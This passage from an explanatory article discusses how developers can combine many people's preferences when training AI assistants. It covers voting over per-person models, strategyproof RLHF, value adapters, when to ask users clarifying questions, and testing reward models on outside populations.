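Rules like this also need more than one comparison from each person, because pooled votes can look the same whether people are indifferent or strongly divided. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under fairly mild assumptions. Learning several reward models also takes more computation or a different training system, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes as a drawback of such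 methods.

### Predicting how people would vote

Virtual democracy is another way to combine preferences. The developer builds a model of each person, uses it to predict what that person would choose in a new case, and puts the predictions to a vote. According to *Generative Social Choice* (2023), researchers have applied the idea to self-driving cars, food donations and kidney exchange.

A vote limits how much one person's extreme preference counts. Suppose five people's models each score a blunt answer against a softened one. One user's model puts the blunt answer ahead by 10, and the other four put it behind by 1 each. Averaging the scores puts the blunt answer ahead by 1.2, so that one user decides the outcome. If each model's higher-scoring answer gets one vote instead, the softened answer wins by four to one.

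Averaging the models before the vote removes this protection. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) averaged models built from 18.3 million judgments by 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They proved that, for models like theirs, nearly every common voting rule would then accept the option that scores highest in the averaged model. This makes decisions fast, but the vote can't correct errors in the average.

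*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead proposes letting a model of each person's preferences vote. Its experiment used Moral Machine data, but visitors made only about 13 comparisons each, too few for accurate individual models, so it used one model per country. A country's model gives little weight to one person's quirks, but also little to the views of that country's minorities.

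Language models could help with the shortage of data. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes models trained to predict which policy proposals a citizen would prefer. Combining a random sample of people with these predictions gave a more accurate estimate of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. An assistant's answers are harder to put to a vote than a fixed list of proposals, because the assistant constantly writes new answers and the system would have to predict everyone's view of each one.

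### Making exaggeration pointless

People who know how the developer will combine their preferences may exaggerate them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators, one who cares only about the first of two qualities and one who cares only about the second. Answer A scores ½ on both qualities, while answer B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second.

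If both annotators are honest, A is worth ½ to each, or 1 in total, and B is worth ¾ in total, so a method that maximizes the total picks A. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike the second quality as much as she likes the first. A then seems worth nothing to her, its apparent total falls to ½, and the method picks B. She gains ¼ and the other annotator loses ½. The researchers prove that with more annotators, one person who exaggerates this way can destroy almost all the value of the result. They also show that MaxMin rewards exaggeration.

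Building on the same line of theorems as Gibbard's, the researchers prove that any method that never rewards dishonesty can do k times worse than the best possible result, where k is the number of annotators. With 100 annotators, such a method may get as little as 1% of the achievable value in the worst case.

As a compromise, they estimate how much each person cares about each quality, take the median, or middle value, for each one, and choose the assistant that does best under a pessimistic reading of the remaining uncertainty. In the example with five people, the median lead for the blunt answer is −1 whether the blunt user reports a lead of 10 or 1,000. Because the estimates are uncertain, people can still gain a little by misreporting, but the limit on that gain halves when each person makes four times as many comparisons.

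Using the median keeps people from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also gives no extra weight to those with greater need. In the earlier warning example, it would leave out the warning because 60% were slightly better off without one. The proof also assumes that the assistant can vary each quality independently, which may not hold if, for example, blunter answers tend to be less accurate. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much value a real assistant would lose.

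### Keeping preferences out of the shared model

A developer can avoid many of these problems by never training the shared model on individual users' tastes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh keep the shared model fixed and train a separate adapter for each of 19 basic values, such as security or achievement. A language model writes the training scenarios and answers, so no user's feedback changes any of the weights.

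A user's questionnaire results only determine which adapters to use. For each request, a classifier gives every value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this by the value's importance to the user. It then uses the two values with the highest products. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, it answers without any of them. In tests with 152 real people's questionnaire results, choosing the relevant values worked better than giving the model the whole profile. This supports storing preferences separately and applying them selectively. However, the 19 values don't include a liking for blunt answers, so the method would miss the blunt user's preference.

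Separation also has a drawback for everyone else, because training on users' complaints has improved models before. A developer who ignores all complaints has to collect the same information from annotators, and one who uses only some needs data from many people to tell common complaints from quirks.

Separate storage can't stop an assistant from applying a user's preference where it would harm someone, so several proposals add limits that apply to everybody. Gârbacea would let tone vary but keep safety information the same for everyone. In a middle category, which covers morally loaded topics, sensitive content and vulnerable users, Gârbacea would allow personalization only with safeguards, such as letting people see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

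Under such limits, the assistant could use the blunt user's profile to shorten her lease summaries, but not to remove a warning about a dangerous combination of medicines. She would sometimes get a warning she doesn't need, but that seems reasonable when the assistant can't tell what she already knows.

Someone has to choose the limits, however, and they can reflect that person's quirks. A cautious staff member could classify ordinary caveats as safety information and so impose a personal taste that users can't switch off. OpenAI's instruction to reward humility had a similar effect on InstructGPT's annotators. Researchers also disagree about where the limits should be. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) personalizes how much toxic language a model uses, because people differ in what they find offensive. Other developers would apply the same toxicity rules to everyone.

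Gârbacea proposes setting the limits through open deliberation and letting people contest them, much as legal systems make rules for people who disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that researchers report what they restrict, who decided on it and whether the restriction affects some groups more than others. These steps would make a quirk in the rules easier to find. Someone still has to decide, though, and open deliberation can give too much influence to the people who take part.

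### Asking before generalizing

When the blunt user asks for no caveats in a lease summary, the assistant can ask whether she means only this document or all her requests. This is useful because, by the earlier formula, the variance in the estimate of what she wants for medicines was still about 1.5 after 400 of her choices about leases. One choice about medicines would reduce it to about 1.1, while another about leases would barely change it. A direct question might do better than either, especially if it names a case such as medicines, because someone who replies "always" to a general question may not have medicines in mind.

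Questions take time, so the assistant should ask only when guessing would be worse on average. Suppose a question loses the user 2 points and a wrong guess about tone loses her 5. If the assistant is 90% sure of her preference, the average loss from guessing is 0.5 points, so it should guess. If it is only 50% sure, the average loss is 2.5 points, so it should ask.

For some requests, a cautious default is better than acting on a guess about what the user wants or asking her. Suppose an unnecessary warning does 1 point of harm, a missing one does 100, and asking does 2. If the assistant is 90% sure she doesn't need the warning, leaving it out does an average of 10 points of harm and including it does 0.9, so the assistant should include it.

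Her answers about scope apply only to her, so the developer has to ask other people to learn what her tenants want. In the earlier shrinkage example, after her 400 answers, one answer from a stranger would reduce the uncertainty about the group's average by about 4%, while one more from her would reduce it by less than a thousandth of 1%.

Research on choosing whom to ask deals mostly with how reliable people are. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) simulated 21 teachers who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they served vegan food. The teachers had the same tastes, but some made more mistakes than others. At each of 100 steps, the learner asked the teacher whose answer it expected would most reduce its error. This worked better than picking teachers at random or always asking the most reliable one.

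A teacher's mistakes help the learner judge how close two options are. A moderately reliable teacher might pick the better restaurant 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point and 88% when it leads by 2. A teacher four times as consistent would pick it 98% of the time when it leads by 1 point and nearly always when it leads by 2, so the learner could hardly tell the two cases apart. The method started with reliable teachers to learn which options were better, and later moved to less reliable ones to learn by how much.

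The simulation gave the learner each teacher's reliability in advance. More importantly, every teacher had the same tastes, so the simulation can't show whether the method would avoid learning one person's quirk. If the blunt user were one of the teachers, the learner would treat her liking for bluntness as evidence that everybody likes it. Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different tastes to future work. A method for such teachers would have to weigh what a new person could reveal about the group against what a known person could reveal about their own preferences.

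When the system knows little about a user, it can fall back on what it has learned from others. One of the methods that Diaconescu and colleagues tested steers a model's internal activity in a direction that reduces toxic language:

user's direction = population direction + γ × g × personal adjustment

γ sets the strength of personalization, and g runs from 0 to 1 according to how confident the system is about the user. For an unknown user, g is zero and the model follows the population direction. However, the method measures confidence by the size of the estimated personal preference, not by the amount of data. A few noisy choices that happened to suggest a strong taste could therefore raise g too soon.

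The population average is also not always the cautious choice. If omitting a needed warning is again 100 times as harmful as including an unnecessary one, the assistant should include the warning by default whenever more than about one reader in 100 needs it, even if most readers would prefer an answer without it.

### Testing on people from elsewhere

Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalize beyond its training data to new answers, new prompts, and people other than its annotators. A test with new prompts but the same annotators checks only the first two. InstructGPT's five-group test used new people, but they came from the same screened team. Chakraborty and colleagues also set aside ten of the 40 users in each group for testing, but GPT-4 had simulated all the users.

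A test for the blunt user's error could begin with 100 pairs of answers to requests about subjects such as leases, medicines and cooking. The two answers in each pair would contain the same facts, but one would be blunt and the other softened. Three groups would judge the same pairs: the annotators who supplied the training data, new people recruited in the same way, and people from a different source. If the training annotators came from a freelancing website, the third group could be a random sample of adults contacted by post.

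Everyone should judge the same pairs, because preferences can appear to reverse between datasets when only the questions have changed. If the reward model predicts the training annotators' choices better than those of new people from the same source, it has probably learned individual quirks. If it does worse still on people from outside that source, it has probably learned a taste common to the annotator pool. Some people should judge a few pairs twice, so that the developer can distinguish the model's errors from the judges' inconsistency.

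To measure the blunt user's own influence, the developer would train three reward models: one without her 400 comparisons, one with them, and one with every choice in them reversed. Each model would then predict how often the outsiders choose the blunt answer. The table gives three hypothetical results, assuming the outsiders actually choose it 40% of the time.

| Without her choices | With her choices | With her choices reversed | Likely explanation |
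|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 42% | 40% | She has little influence on predictions about others |
| 41% | 60% | 24% | The model treats her quirk as a common preference |
| 60% | 61% | 59% | The annotator pool likes bluntness more than the outsiders do |

Reversing her choices keeps the prompts and the amount of data the same, so any difference between the last two models must come from what she chose or from chance variation in training. Repeating the training a few times would show how large that variation is. The developer should also repeat the test for several other contributors, including some who supplied most of the comparisons on a narrow subject.

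With 400 outsiders, the margin of error on the 40% would be about 5 percentage points. With only 40, it would be about 15 points if people's tastes were strong and consistent, no matter how many pairs each person judged. The main costs are recruiting these people and training the extra models, so a developer might run the full test on a small reward model and only part of it on the finished assistant.

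The finished assistant needs its own test, because it could predict other people's tastes correctly and still be blunt with them. The developer could count how many of its answers to new users are blunt. The developer could also repeat the earlier check by asking the assistant how common her taste is, with and without her profile in the input.

A personalized assistant can also seem to fit individual users when it has only improved for everyone. Diaconescu and colleagues checked for this by randomly swapping users' profiles and measuring whether each method reduced the kinds of toxicity each user disliked most. The method that came closest to users' preferred responses overall, cutting the average distance by 47%, was among the worst on this check because it had mostly made the language safer for everyone. A developer who looked only at the 47% could wrongly conclude that the assistant had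 learned each user's tastes.
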